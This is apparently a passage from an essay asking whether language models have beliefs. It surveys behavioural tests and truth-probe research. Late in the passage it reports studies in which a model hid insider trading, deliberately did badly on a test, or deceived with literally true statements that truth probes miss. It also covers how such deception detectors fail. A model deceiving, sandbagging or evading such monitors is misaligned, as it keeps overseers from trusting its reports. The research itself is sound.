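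On Konolige's deduction model, an agent believes whatever it can derive by its own rules, so the language model may have believed the conclusion before it wrote anything down, if we count the written working as its own derivation. But people usually don't need to write anything down to see that dogs are warm-blooded if mammals are. Needing to do so for such a short step suggests that the two facts are less closely connected in the model than they would be in a person.

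### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported a more surprising failure. They trained GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, but always with the name and description in the same order. When the description came first in training, the model gave the right name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the right description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the name came first, it gave the right description from the name half the time, but never the right name from the description.

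GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it correctly answered that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer but couldn't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

The models don't seem to have trouble with the logic. If "A is B" is in the prompt, they can easily work out that B is A. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) separated the two possible causes in a controlled experiment and blamed the order of the training text, not a failure to understand inverse relations. (Some reversals really are invalid, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out. "Priya is a doctor" doesn't tell you who the doctor is. But Barrington's film had only one director.)

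People forget directors' names too, but they can often pick the right one from a list. After training, GPT-3 gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the same set. It is therefore hard to say that GPT-3 believed that Daphne Barrington directed the film, although it had learned what to print after her name. Berglund and colleagues caution that models learn to predict what people would write, so a model might have drawn the inference without showing it in its answers. Even if so, its answers give us no reason to ascribe the belief to it.

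Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that fairly small models still scored near 0% on four reversal tests after ordinary next-token training. Models did better when the researchers trained them to restore hidden parts of each sentence. On the invented celebrities, models trained with the two versions of this method scored 86.4% and 45%. But the score fell to zero when the researchers never hid the name, so the models could produce the name only if they had practised producing it. The fact and its reverse also seemed to be stored separately inside the network, although the researchers' method could have missed a more complicated link.

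Chaudhry and colleagues found that thinking helps a little. A model could suggest possible names and then check each one by recalling what it had learned about that person. This worked better than chance, but the model often got the checks wrong and did far worse than when the facts were in its prompt.

The largest models do better on reverse questions about real facts. Calderon and colleagues found that their models had more trouble with reverse questions than with direct ones, but not when the models could choose from several answers. In this respect, these models are more like a forgetful person than GPT-3 was. However, *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) observes that common facts probably appear in both orders in a large training set, which may be why people took so long to notice the problem. So a model that answers questions about Tom Cruise's mother in both directions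 may have one belief about her, or it may have learned two separate sentences.

Goldstein and Levinstein distinguish between a model's weights and its activations. While the sentence about Barrington is in the prompt, the activations carry it and the model can use it in either direction, but when only the weights carry it, the model may be able to use it in just one. The same model could therefore hold the fact in a belief-like way during a conversation and lose much of its ability to use the fact when the conversation ends.

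### One fact in several languages

Church used German to argue that a belief is not tied to English words. If he was right, a model that believes something it learned from German text should also be able to report it in English. This is hard to test with well-known facts, because training data from the Internet usually includes them in both languages.

In 2025 Omer Goldman and colleagues at Google tried to get round this with a test called ECLeKTic. They looked for subjects with a Wikipedia article in only one of 12 languages, and asked 384 questions about them in all 12. A model that had learned the answer from the article would have to carry it over to the other 11 languages. All eight models in the study had trouble with this, even on questions they could answer in the language of the article.

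A model could fail in this way even if it holds the relevant fact. Suppose it has read about a village mayor in Hebrew and doesn't recognise his name in Latin letters. It may then not connect the fact about him to a question that uses the Latin spelling.

Language also affects what people recall. In a 2007 study, Viorica Marian and Margarita Kaushanskaya asked people who spoke both Mandarin and English to name a statue of someone standing with a raised arm and looking into the distance. They were more likely to say the Statue of Liberty when asked in English and a statue of Mao when asked in Mandarin. Their beliefs about statues presumably didn't change with the language, since either answer would have made sense to them if somebody had suggested it. We could test whether the same is true of a model by offering it a few possible answers in the second language.

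### Standing firm

A believer shouldn't give way to a challenge that contains no new evidence. In 2023 Philippe Laban and colleagues asked ten models questions and then challenged their answers, for example with "Are you sure?" On average, the models changed their answers 46% of the time and became less accurate. Developers have since replaced all of these models.

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, tried to predict which answers a model will change. Suppose a model assigns equal confidence to the claims that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also rates the claim that Oslo is in Sweden as plausible. Its answer about Oslo then looks more likely to change, but its confidence in that answer alone doesn't show this.

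The measure works as follows. Take a claim *P* that the model accepts, and all the other claims *x* in the test that it doesn't reject. For each *x*, estimate how probable the model takes *P* to be given *x*, and check whether this stays above the threshold *t* for belief. The stability of *P* is the share of these claims for which it does:

$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\text{number of claims } x \text{ with } \Pr(P \mid x) > t}{\text{number of claims } x}$$

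If the probability of *P* stays above the threshold alongside eight claims out of ten, its stability is 0.8. The researchers estimated these probabilities from the models' activations instead of asking the models for them. They used probes that sorted statements into true, false and neither.

They applied the measure to 12 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion weights, using statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Statements about cities were the most stable, with a typical score of 0.88, compared with 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for words.

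To test whether stability scores predict how a model responds to objections, researchers paired claims that the model held with similar confidence but different stability. They asked the model whether each claim was true and then objected three times. Confidence in the less stable claims changed more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. But the differences were small, typically one to three percentage points per objection, and in 24 of the 36 combinations the margin of error included zero. The measure is therefore promising but not yet much use for predicting what a given model will do.

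Standing firm isn't always a virtue either. A model that never gave up a false claim would score well for stability, but Helton would deny that it believed the claim if it couldn't respond to good evidence. The experiment with chimpanzees was better in one respect, because it compared strong evidence with weak evidence. A similar test for models would compare "Are you sure?" with, say, a page from a reliable atlas. (Researchers have also challenged models on false claims that they had implanted by further training.)

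### Probabilities that don't add up

People are more confident of some things than of others, so researchers can also test a model by asking it for probabilities. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.8 to the claim that a drug works and 0.35 to the claim that it doesn't. Exactly one of these claims is true, so by the rules of probability the numbers should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.15. Philosophers and statisticians call such probabilities *incoherent*.

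The usual argument that incoherence is a fault involves betting. Someone who gives a probability of 0.8 to the drug working should consider 80p a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it works. If she also gives a probability of 0.35 to the drug not working, she should consider 35p a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it doesn't. If she buys both, she pays £1.15. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so she gets back £1 and loses 15p whether or not the drug works.

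If the two probabilities add up to less than 1, she loses by selling the tickets instead. At 0.11 and 0.42, for example, she would sell both for 53p and then have to pay out £1. In general, her sure loss in pounds is

$$\left| P(\text{claim}) + P(\text{denial}) - 1 \right|$$

*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) used this quantity to test two different systems. Jev, made by TypeSafe, is a *typed-decision model*, which reads a text and a question with fixed answers and returns probabilities instead of sentences. Qwen3.8-27B is an ordinary language model, which the researchers ran with its thinking switched off.

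The researchers used 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which was correct. In 100 of the items, the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The other 60 were medical research questions. For each label, they asked whether it was correct and, separately, whether it was not, which gave 480 pairs of questions.

The sum of Jev's probabilities for a pair differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, equivalent to a sure loss of about 6p on two £1 tickets. This difference was about five times what random variation between identical requests would explain. When the researchers asked about the three labels separately, Jev's probabilities added up to 1.14 on average.

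Qwen gave probabilities in two ways, through the probability it assigned to "yes" as its next token and through a number it was asked to write down. The average miss was 0.293 by the first method and 0.122 by the second. Qwen rejected both a statement and its denial in 196 of the 480 pairs under the next-token method, but tended to accept both when it wrote numbers. So it isn't clear that Qwen had a single degree of confidence for either method to measure.

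These results cover one specialised system and one mid-sized language model, and other models may do much better. Li and colleagues mention another comparison in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its denial added up to almost exactly 1. Dies and colleagues also found that their models' probabilities were almost never exactly coherent, but usually needed only small adjustments to become coherent.

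People's probabilities are incoherent too. When people judge the chances of three or more possibilities separately, their answers tend to add up to more than 1, as Jev's did. In a 1983 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an outspoken woman called Linda who had been concerned about social justice as a student. About 85% of the people they asked thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Nobody concluded that these people had no beliefs about Linda, and a theory that required beliefs to be coherent would imply that almost nobody has any.

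### Moore's paradox

G. E. Moore's own 1942 example of his paradox was "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did". Both halves could be true, since people forget trips to the pictures. Priya can say the same thing about Tom without absurdity ("Tom went to the pictures, but he doesn't believe that he did"), and she can say it about her own past beliefs. It becomes absurd only when she says it about what she believes now.

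With *p* for the claim and *B* for "I believe that", the sentence has the form

$$p \land \neg B(p)$$

Moore explained this by the link between asserting and believing. When Priya asserts the first half of the sentence, she implies that she believes she went to the pictures, and in the second half she says that she doesn't believe it.

This explains why it is absurd to say the sentence, but it also seems absurd to believe it. If Priya believed it, she would believe its first half, *p*. But then its second half, that she doesn't believe *p*, would be false. So although the sentence can be true, nobody can be right in believing it of herself.

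If the absurdity comes from the act of assertion, it should disappear when someone only recites the words. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether language models are sensitive to this. They used 12 models, 11 of them open-weight models from three families and the other Claude Haiku 5.5, and 200 simple propositions such as "The side gate is closed". For each one, they asked the models whether it makes sense for a woman called Robin to say things like:

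- "The side gate is closed, but that's okay."
- "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that."
- "The side gate is closed, but it isn't."

Overall, the models accepted the first sentence most often, Moore's sentence less often, and the third least often. People rank such sentences in the same order. Rewording Moore's sentence generally made no difference, so the models hadn't just memorised that one particular wording is odd.

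The researchers then put the same sentence in a different situation. Robin is in a classroom, where a teacher asks her to read out the line on her worksheet and add a comment. The worksheet says "The side gate is closed". Robin reads it out and adds "but I don't believe that", which makes sense here. The models accepted the sentence much more often in this case, by 53 percentage points when they could reason before answering and by 40 when they couldn't. The classroom made little difference to "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", where Robin isn't reading the first half. So the models responded to whether she was reading or asserting, not just to the presence of a worksheet.

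### Speakers and listeners

A person might get these answers right by thinking about when she would say such a thing herself. To test whether models do this, Zheng and colleagues described 12 situations Robin might be in and asked each model how likely Robin was to say various sentences in each one. These answers showed how the model predicts what a speaker will say. Separately, they gave the model one of Robin's sentences and asked how likely she was to be in each situation, which showed how the model interprets what a speaker says.

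In one sort of situation, Robin has good evidence that something is safe, such as a glass walkway high above the ground, but it frightens her and she doesn't believe it's safe. When asked what she would say, most of the models expected her to say that the walkway isn't safe, and not "It's safe, but I don't believe it is". They seemed to follow the rule that people should assert only what they believe, whatever their evidence. But when the same models were told that Robin had said "It's safe, but I don't believe it is", they took her to be in this sort of situation, where they had expected her not to say it. Reasoning before answering made such mismatches more common.

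When they wrote out their reasoning, the Qwen models and Claude Haiku mentioned Moore by name more than 89% of the time. If the question gave no context, the models usually rejected the sentence by citing a rule about assertion. They never worked out what Robin could properly assert from her evidence and beliefs. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models know the paradox as a fact about certain sentences, not as a requirement on anyone who asserts something.

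Part of the mismatch may come from how it was measured. The test treated a sentence as one that a speaker would never say if the model gave it a probability below a cutoff, which was between 4% and 15% depending on the model. Suppose Robin would say the odd sentence 3% of the time on the walkway and 0.1% of the time in another, equally likely situation. Someone who hears her say it should conclude that she is probably on the walkway, since that is 30 times as likely. That conclusion is sound, but the test would count it as a mismatch because 3% is below the cutoff.

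The cutoff doesn't explain why the models kept citing a rule. However, the researchers acknowledge that written reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer, and that larger commercial models may behave differently. A philosophy student asked about Moore's sentence will probably mention Moore too. She learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, but she also follows the requirement when she talks about her own trips to the pictures.

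### Can a chatbot assert anything?

The experiment was about Robin's assertions. It leaves open whether a chatbot that prints "The side gate is closed" asserts this itself or is more like Robin with her worksheet.

The philosopher Reto Gubelmann argued in 2024 that language models can't assert anything. In his view, using language is nearly always a way of acting, acting requires intentions, and only autonomous organisms have intentions. He regards a language model as a mechanism that people built for their own purposes. He thinks models have taken a first step towards autonomy, so they may eventually be able to make assertions. The claim about organisms is the most doubtful part of his argument. Lederman and Mahowald would look for intentions in what a model does, and an interpretationist would ask why being alive should matter.

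Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne, in *Chatting with Bots*, think there is a good case both for and against the view that chatbots make assertions. People ask chatbots questions, rely on the answers and complain when they are false, as they do with assertions. But someone who asserts something normally takes responsibility for it, and it is hard to see how a chatbot could do that, since people can stop trusting it but can't make it feel ashamed.

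Williams and Bayne consider two compromises and find neither satisfactory. One is that the developer asserts things through the chatbot, as a company does through a spokesman. But the developer usually doesn't know what the chatbot is telling a particular user. The other is that users only pretend that the chatbot is telling them things, as if taking part in a story. But users really do rely on what it tells them, for example when they follow its directions to a station.

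Williams and Bayne base their own proposal on how children learn to make assertions. A toddler who says "Doggy gone" is doing something like asserting, before she understands any of the responsibilities that come with it. They call this *proto-assertion* and think that chatbots do something similar. This seems a fair description of how people use chatbots, but it doesn't settle whether chatbots have beliefs. The toddler presumably believes that the dog has gone, and we have evidence of this besides her words, such as her looking for it behind the sofa.

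### Understanding talk about belief

The toddler also shows that having beliefs is different from understanding what people say about beliefs. She can believe that the dog has gone without knowing what "believe" means. A machine might explain Moore's paradox perfectly without believing anything.

In *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues tested how well language models understand statements about belief and knowledge. They gave 24 models 13,000 questions about belief, knowledge and fact. In one kind of question, the user says that he believes something and then asks whether he believes it. The correct answer is yes, even if the belief is false. But GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% when the belief was true to 64.4% when it was false, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. The newer models in the study were right 95% of the time when the false belief was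 somebody else's, but only 62.6% of the time when it was the user's own.

The models may have failed because developers train them to correct users' mistakes. If a user says he believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model trained this way may reply that it isn't, without answering the question about what he believes. That would explain why the models did better with other people's beliefs, since there is less reason to correct a third person's mistake. These models are also more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

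The study provides little evidence about whether the models themselves believe that Canberra is the capital. A model that keeps correcting a user who thinks it is Sydney behaves more as if it believes the capital is Canberra than a model that doesn't correct the user. Failing the test should count as evidence that a model has no beliefs only for those who, like Davidson, think that having beliefs requires having the concept of belief.

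### Inconsistent people and consistent characters

A single failure on one of these tests doesn't necessarily show that a model lacks the belief being tested, because people fail in similar ways. How the model fails matters more. Someone who can't remember who directed a film may remember when she hears the name, and the people who got the question about Linda wrong can usually see the mistake when somebody explains it. If a model gives the right answer after a hint or some time to think, it is reasonable to say that it held the fact but had trouble recalling it. GPT-3 showed no sign of holding the fact about Daphne Barrington. Even so, that failure counts only against its having a belief about her film, and it could still have beliefs about other things, such as Canberra.

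Success is also hard to interpret. Developers can train a model to pass any of these tests, or add a logic program as BeliefBank did, and Block's table of conversations would pass them all. That table is too large to exist, so it is no reason to dismiss a real model's success. Role-play is a more ordinary problem. Suppose a user asks a good model to play a character who believes that the earth is flat. The model can state the character's view in several wordings and in German, conclude that ships might fall off the edge, give a coherent pair of probabilities, and maintain the view when the user objects. It could pass every test for believing that the earth is flat and then, when the user ends the game, pass them all for believing that it is round.

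## Readings of what language models represent inside

Suppose one model is playing a character who thinks the earth is flat, and another has learned from its training text that the earth is flat. They might give the same answers until the first model stops playing the character. Researchers can look at each network's activations before then, but they have to work out what these numbers represent.

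The usual tool for reading what a language model represents is a *truth probe*, a simple classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones using the model's activations.

### How to make a truth probe

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used about the simplest method there is:

1. Write a list of statements that are plainly true or plainly false, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and label each one.
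2. Run each statement through the language model and save the activations from one layer at the end of the sentence. Information in these networks only moves forward through the text, so the activations at earlier words can't reflect the whole statement.
3. Average the activations for the true statements, average those for the false ones, and subtract the second average from the first.
4. Check whether the result can sort statements that were not on the list.

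If $\mu^{+}$ is the average for the true statements and $\mu^{-}$ the average for the false ones, step 3 gives

$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

One kind of probe classifies statements using the direction in a model's activations from the average false statement to the average true one. Real activations consist of thousands of numbers, but suppose there were only two. If the true statements average (3, 2) and the false ones (1, 1), the direction is (2, 1), and the point halfway between the averages is (2, 1.5). A new statement with activations (2.5, 1) differs from the halfway point by (0.5, −0.5). Multiplying each of these numbers by the matching number in the direction and adding the results gives 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.5) = 0.5. This is above zero, so the probe classifies the statement as true.

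The probe never sees the sentence, and making it doesn't change the language model.

### Probes with and without labels

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a more complicated probe, a small neural network, on the activations of a model with 6.7 billion weights. They used about 6,000 statements labelled true or false, on six subjects including animals, companies and chemical elements. To check that the probe wasn't only picking up facts about one subject, they trained it on five subjects and tested it on the sixth. It did well, which suggested that the model's activations differed between true and false statements in a similar way across subjects.

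A probe would be most useful for statements that people don't know to be true or false, but people can't label those statements to train it. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) trained a probe without labels. They wrote out each yes-or-no question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No", and required only that the probe's two probabilities behave like those of a claim and its denial.

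If $p^{+}$ is the probe's probability for the "Yes" version and $p^{-}$ its probability for the "No" version, the penalty for that pair is

$$L = (1 - p^{+} - p^{-})^2 + \min(p^{+}, p^{-})^2$$

The first part penalises inconsistency, since the two probabilities should add up to 1. A probe could satisfy this part by answering 0.5 to everything, so the second part penalises a lack of confidence. An algorithm then adjusts the probe to make the average penalty over all pairs as small as possible. Here is the penalty for some possible answers about whether Canberra is the capital of Australia:

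| "Yes" | "No" | Inconsistency | Lack of confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The last two rows have the same penalty, so the method can divide answers into two groups but can't tell which group is the true one. Burns and colleagues scored each probe using whichever labelling of the two groups was more accurate, so no probe could score below 50%. The third and fourth rows show that the probe's numbers also don't measure the model's confidence. A model might be only 60% sure, but the probe gets a lower penalty by reporting 99%.

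On ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. Probes trained with labels were right 83.7% of the time. The most interesting test began each prompt with several wrongly answered questions. This reduced the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model seemed to still represent the right answer while printing the wrong one. However, the wrong answers mostly didn't mislead the other models, so there was little difference for a probe to detect.

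Marks and Tegmark used Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion weights. They checked whether their probes were only distinguishing probable text from improbable text. After "The city of Paris is not in", a model assigns the highest probability of any country to France, which makes the statement false. The more probable negated statements about cities therefore tended to be false, so a probe that detected only probability would have misclassified many of them.

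They also looked for where a model represents whether a statement is true. They gave it a few statements marked "TRUE" or "FALSE", ending with an unmarked one that placed Chicago in Canada. Then they ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago" and copied activations from the second run into the first, one position at a time. Copying the activations at the end of the statement made the model much more likely to print "TRUE", although its prompt still contained "Chicago". By changing activations at such positions along the direction they had found with their probes, they could get the model to treat false statements as true and true ones as false.

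### The trouble with "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt both of the earlier kinds of probe for a Llama model with 33 billion weights. Their version of Azaria and Mitchell's probe was right about 81–83% of the time on statements of scientific fact. When they negated the statements, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%, which is worse than guessing. They then trained new probes on the original scientific statements and some negated statements about companies, but the new probes were right about the negated scientific statements only 53–60% of the time.

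Marks and Tegmark suggested a reason why a probe could do worse than guessing. Suppose that a model's activations contain a direction $T$ for truth and another direction $A$ for close association, such as the association between Beijing and China. Among ordinary statements, the true ones are high on both, so a probe trained on them finds roughly $T + A$. Among negated statements, the true ones are high on truth but low on association, because "Beijing is not in Peru" is true. The direction that separates them is $T - A$. How well the first probe does on negated statements depends on the product of the two directions:

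$$(T + A)\cdot(T - A) = |T|^2 - |A|^2$$

If association is the stronger signal, the directions for plain and negated statements are more than 90 degrees apart, and the probe gets negated statements backwards. If the two signals are equally strong, the directions are at right angles and the probe does no better than chance on negated statements. Marks and Tegmark saw both patterns in the early and middle layers of a model with 13 billion weights, and in later layers the directions lined up. In 2024 Lennart Bürger and two colleagues found that a similar two-part description fitted several other models, and that a probe using only the truth part could handle negation.

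The problem with "not" turned out to be fixable, as Levinstein and Herrmann expected, but their more general objection doesn't depend on it. A probe learns to predict the labels, and on any usable list of statements, many properties besides truth match the labels. The probe might have found "true and commonly believed", "true or asserted in textbooks" or "accepted by the scientific community". Researchers can rule out the first by including true statements that most people don't believe. The last is much harder to rule out, because the people who write the labels usually have to rely on scientists to know which statements are true.

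The method without labels has a worse version of this problem. A probe can have a penalty of zero by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether somebody called Alice would answer "Yes". It only has to give the "Yes" version a probability of 1 when the property is present and 0 when it is absent, and do the reverse for the "No" version. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) makes this argument and describes an experiment with film reviews. When the researchers added Alice's opinion of the film to each review, the probes tended to sort the reviews by her opinion instead of by whether the review was favourable.

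### What probes track now

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, asked why a network trained only to predict text would have a truth direction. Their explanation starts from the fact that true statements tend to appear near other true statements. A network should therefore predict more true statements after accurate text and more mistakes after inaccurate text, which requires comparing the text with what the network has stored. They trained a very small network on text of this kind. It quickly memorised individual facts, and much later began to separate true statements from false ones along a line, which improved its predictions. They found signs of the same pattern in larger pretrained models.

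This explanation gives some support to Levinstein and Herrmann's view that predicting text can reward keeping track of the truth. It also makes the reading harder to interpret, because the small network uses its truth direction to identify what kind of text it is processing, much as Priya might notice that a second-hand atlas is full of errors.

Probes have become more general. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that more capable language models tend to have a consistent truth direction, though not all models do, and that probes trained on simple statements often worked on logically more complex ones and on answers to questions. Also in 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes to detect deception in a Llama model with 70 billion weights and tested them on scenarios in which the model hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on a test. One probe caught 95–99%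 of the deceptive answers when its threshold was set to flag only 1% of ordinary chats. The researchers still thought this was not good enough to rely on.

Probes can be improved by adding a third class for statements that a model holds to be neither true nor false. A model trained on no text about a village can hardly believe that its mayor is called Dov or that he isn't, but a two-way probe will still classify the statement as one or the other. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) argue that earlier probes rested on three mistaken assumptions, and they built one that sorts statements into more than two classes. Dies and colleagues used such a probe to measure how stable a model's claims are.

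Other weaknesses remain. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models can reliably deceive without saying anything false. Suppose Priya asks whether Tom ate her yoghurt, and he truthfully replies that he had toast for breakfast. A perfect truth probe would classify his answer as true and so miss the deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) proposes aiming detectors at particular kinds of deception. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) deals with two further faults: failures during role-play, and a reliance on spurious correlations, which is much the same fault that Levinstein and Herrmann found in the probes of 2023.

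### Four conditions, applied

Finding a property that goes with truth is not the same as finding a belief, so Herrmann and Levinstein tried to say what else it would take. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* looks inside the model because the usual ways of measuring human beliefs don't work on it. We can find out whether Priya thinks rain is more likely than snow by offering her a pound if it rains or a pound if it snows. A language model can't collect the pound and may not want it. (Smolin (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, is more hopeful about behaviour. He found that a single degree of belief, worked out from a capable model's answers, helps to predict its answers to new prompts.)

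*Accuracy* is the first of the four conditions. Azaria and Mitchell's kind of probe met it on the original statements but failed it on the negated ones. The condition applies only to questions that the model ought to get right and whose answers we know, so it cannot test a reading of what a model holds true about free will or next year's economy. A model trained entirely on false texts might have reasonable beliefs that were nearly all false, and this condition would miss them. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this limitation because checking whether a statement is true is much easier than checking whether a model was reasonable to hold it.

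*Coherence* is easier to achieve, but a probe can be coherent without separating true statements from false ones, as Levinstein and Herrmann found when they tried to repeat the label-free method. At one layer, their probe gave ordinary statements an average probability of 0.968 and negated statements 0.035. These add up to almost exactly 1, so the probe was close to perfectly coherent. But about half the ordinary statements were false, and the probe's accuracy was only 55%. It was detecting which sentences contained a "not". Full coherence also requires a reading to work for combinations of statements. A probe that works on "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" should also work on the two joined by "and", and should give the same result in either order.

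*Uniformity* means that the same way of reading works for every subject. Marks and Tegmark found that in the Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights, true statements of the form "x is larger than y" lay in the opposite direction from true statements of the form "x is smaller than y". In the model with 70 billion weights, both lay in the same direction. The smaller model therefore fails this condition, at least for single directions, and the larger one comes closer to meeting it.

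A believer may not have to represent truth uniformly across subjects. A person's brain may well store facts about numbers and facts about cities quite differently, and nobody would conclude that the person lacks beliefs about either. Herrmann and Levinstein say that the uniformity condition is practical. If a model tracked the truth differently for each subject, it would in some sense have beliefs, but there would be no single representation from which we could read them.

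The last condition, *use*, requires the model to rely on the representation to produce its output. Marks and Tegmark's changes to the activations are evidence of use, but only in the narrow task of printing "TRUE" or "FALSE". Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a better test. A researcher would find the model's representation that umbrellas keep people dry, push it towards "false", and ask the model what to take on a walk in the rain. If the model now recommended a newspaper, it was using the representation to give advice. Such tests are hard to design in general, because the researcher has to know the model's goal. A model whose goal is to inform its user and one whose goal is to mislead him would both use the fact about umbrellas but recommend different things.

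### Two models that recommend flights

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, tested use on a task where the right beliefs can be calculated. A user repeatedly chooses one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The assistant doesn't know how much the user cares about each of these, but it sees every choice and has to recommend a flight in the next round. An ideal reasoner starts with some probability for every possible set of preferences $\theta$ and revises it after each choice:

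$$P(\theta \mid \text{all choices so far}) \propto P(\text{latest choice} \mid \theta) \times P(\theta \mid \text{earlier choices})$$

It then recommends the flight with the highest expected value for the user.

The researchers compared two versions of a model with 9 billion weights. One was trained to copy the ideal reasoner's recommendations, and the other on the flights users actually chose. The first version agreed with the ideal reasoner 84% of the time and the second 69% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Probes could recover something like the ideal reasoner's beliefs about the user from the middle layers of both versions, but more accurately in the first.

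The researchers couldn't yet tell whether those beliefs affected either version's recommendations. More accurate readings of the beliefs didn't go with better recommendations, and a network can carry information that it never uses. To find out, they averaged the activations from 500 clear examples of each preference, such as a liking for cheap flights, and mixed the result half and half with the model's own activations. They checked whether the recommendation changed when the new belief implied that it should and stayed the same when it didn't. The version trained on the ideal reasoner scored 0.77 on this test and the version trained on real choices scored 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. Mixing in random numbers of the same size made hardly any difference.

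So the first version uses the belief to some extent, and the second seems to carry much the same kind of belief without using it. The researchers also read off each version's beliefs and gave them to an ordinary program that calculated the best flight. For the first version, the program did only slightly better than the model, with 86% agreement against 84%. For the second, agreement rose from 69% to 78%. The larger gain suggests that the second version carried useful information that it wasn't using.

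The interventions also showed that such a belief can be spread across many layers and positions in the text. Changing the activations at one word and one layer had no effect, so the researchers had to change them at eight layers and 33 positions. In the upper layers, a probe could still read the belief, but changing it there no longer affected the recommendation. A probe's success therefore doesn't show that the model uses what the probe reads. Even the better model's belief is narrow. It concerns one user's taste in flights, and the experiments don't show that the model would use it to recommend a hotel.

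### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

In each of these experiments, the researchers decided in advance what to look for. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) sets a more ambitious goal, which he calls *thought logging*. He would like a system that keeps a running list of a machine's attitudes. While the machine plays chess, the log might record that it aims to win, that it judges with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and that it now aims to make that move.

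Much research on what language models represent looks for concepts, which are only parts of beliefs. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic broke down the activations of its model Claude 3 Sonnet into combinations of 34 million units, of which only about a hundred were active at a time. One unit was active when a text or picture involved the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers increased that unit's activation, the model brought the bridge into everything it wrote. But a concept of the bridge is not a belief about it. Chalmers gives the example of a machine in which the concepts of killing and of humans are both active. The machine could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to.

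Identifying a proposition in a model requires knowing which concepts belong together. If a text says that Greg lives in Italy and Anna lives in Spain, all four concepts are active in the model, but a list of them would not show who lives where. Chalmers describes work by Jiahai Feng and colleagues, who found that the activations for a name and its country share a kind of tag. They used one probe to read names, another to read countries and a third to match the tags, which let them recover the proposition that Greg lives in Italy. Their method works only for a few kinds of simple sentences.

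A machine could represent the proposition that Australia has moved its capital to Hobart as something it takes to be true, as a premise for a story, as what the user thinks, or as a goal. Finding the proposition inside a model is therefore not enough to show that the model believes it. Truth probes come closest to detecting an attitude, because they classify statements as true or false based on the model's internal states. But all four attitudes might involve marking the statement as true in some way. If a probe classifies the Hobart sentence as true in the middle of a story, that doesn't show that the model holds the claim in the same way it holds that Canberra is the capital.

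Chalmers is careful with the word "belief" for a different reason. Beliefs are usually understood as mental states, so calling a machine's state a belief suggests that the machine has a mind, which is very controversial. He proposes to speak of *generalised* propositional attitudes, which don't require a mind. A thermostat could have them, since it represents the temperature and has a target temperature. This is much like Schwitzgebel's belief\*. Chalmers treats whether machines have real beliefs as a separate question, and he expects part of it to be a dispute about words, because several different things deserve to be called "belief".

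Another difficulty is that the two Arts have different beliefs although they are the same inside. If what a machine's states are about also depends on its surroundings, no one can compile a thought log from its activations alone. Chalmers would either give the system that writes the log some facts about the machine's surroundings or have it record only what doesn't depend on them.

### When the inside and the answer disagree

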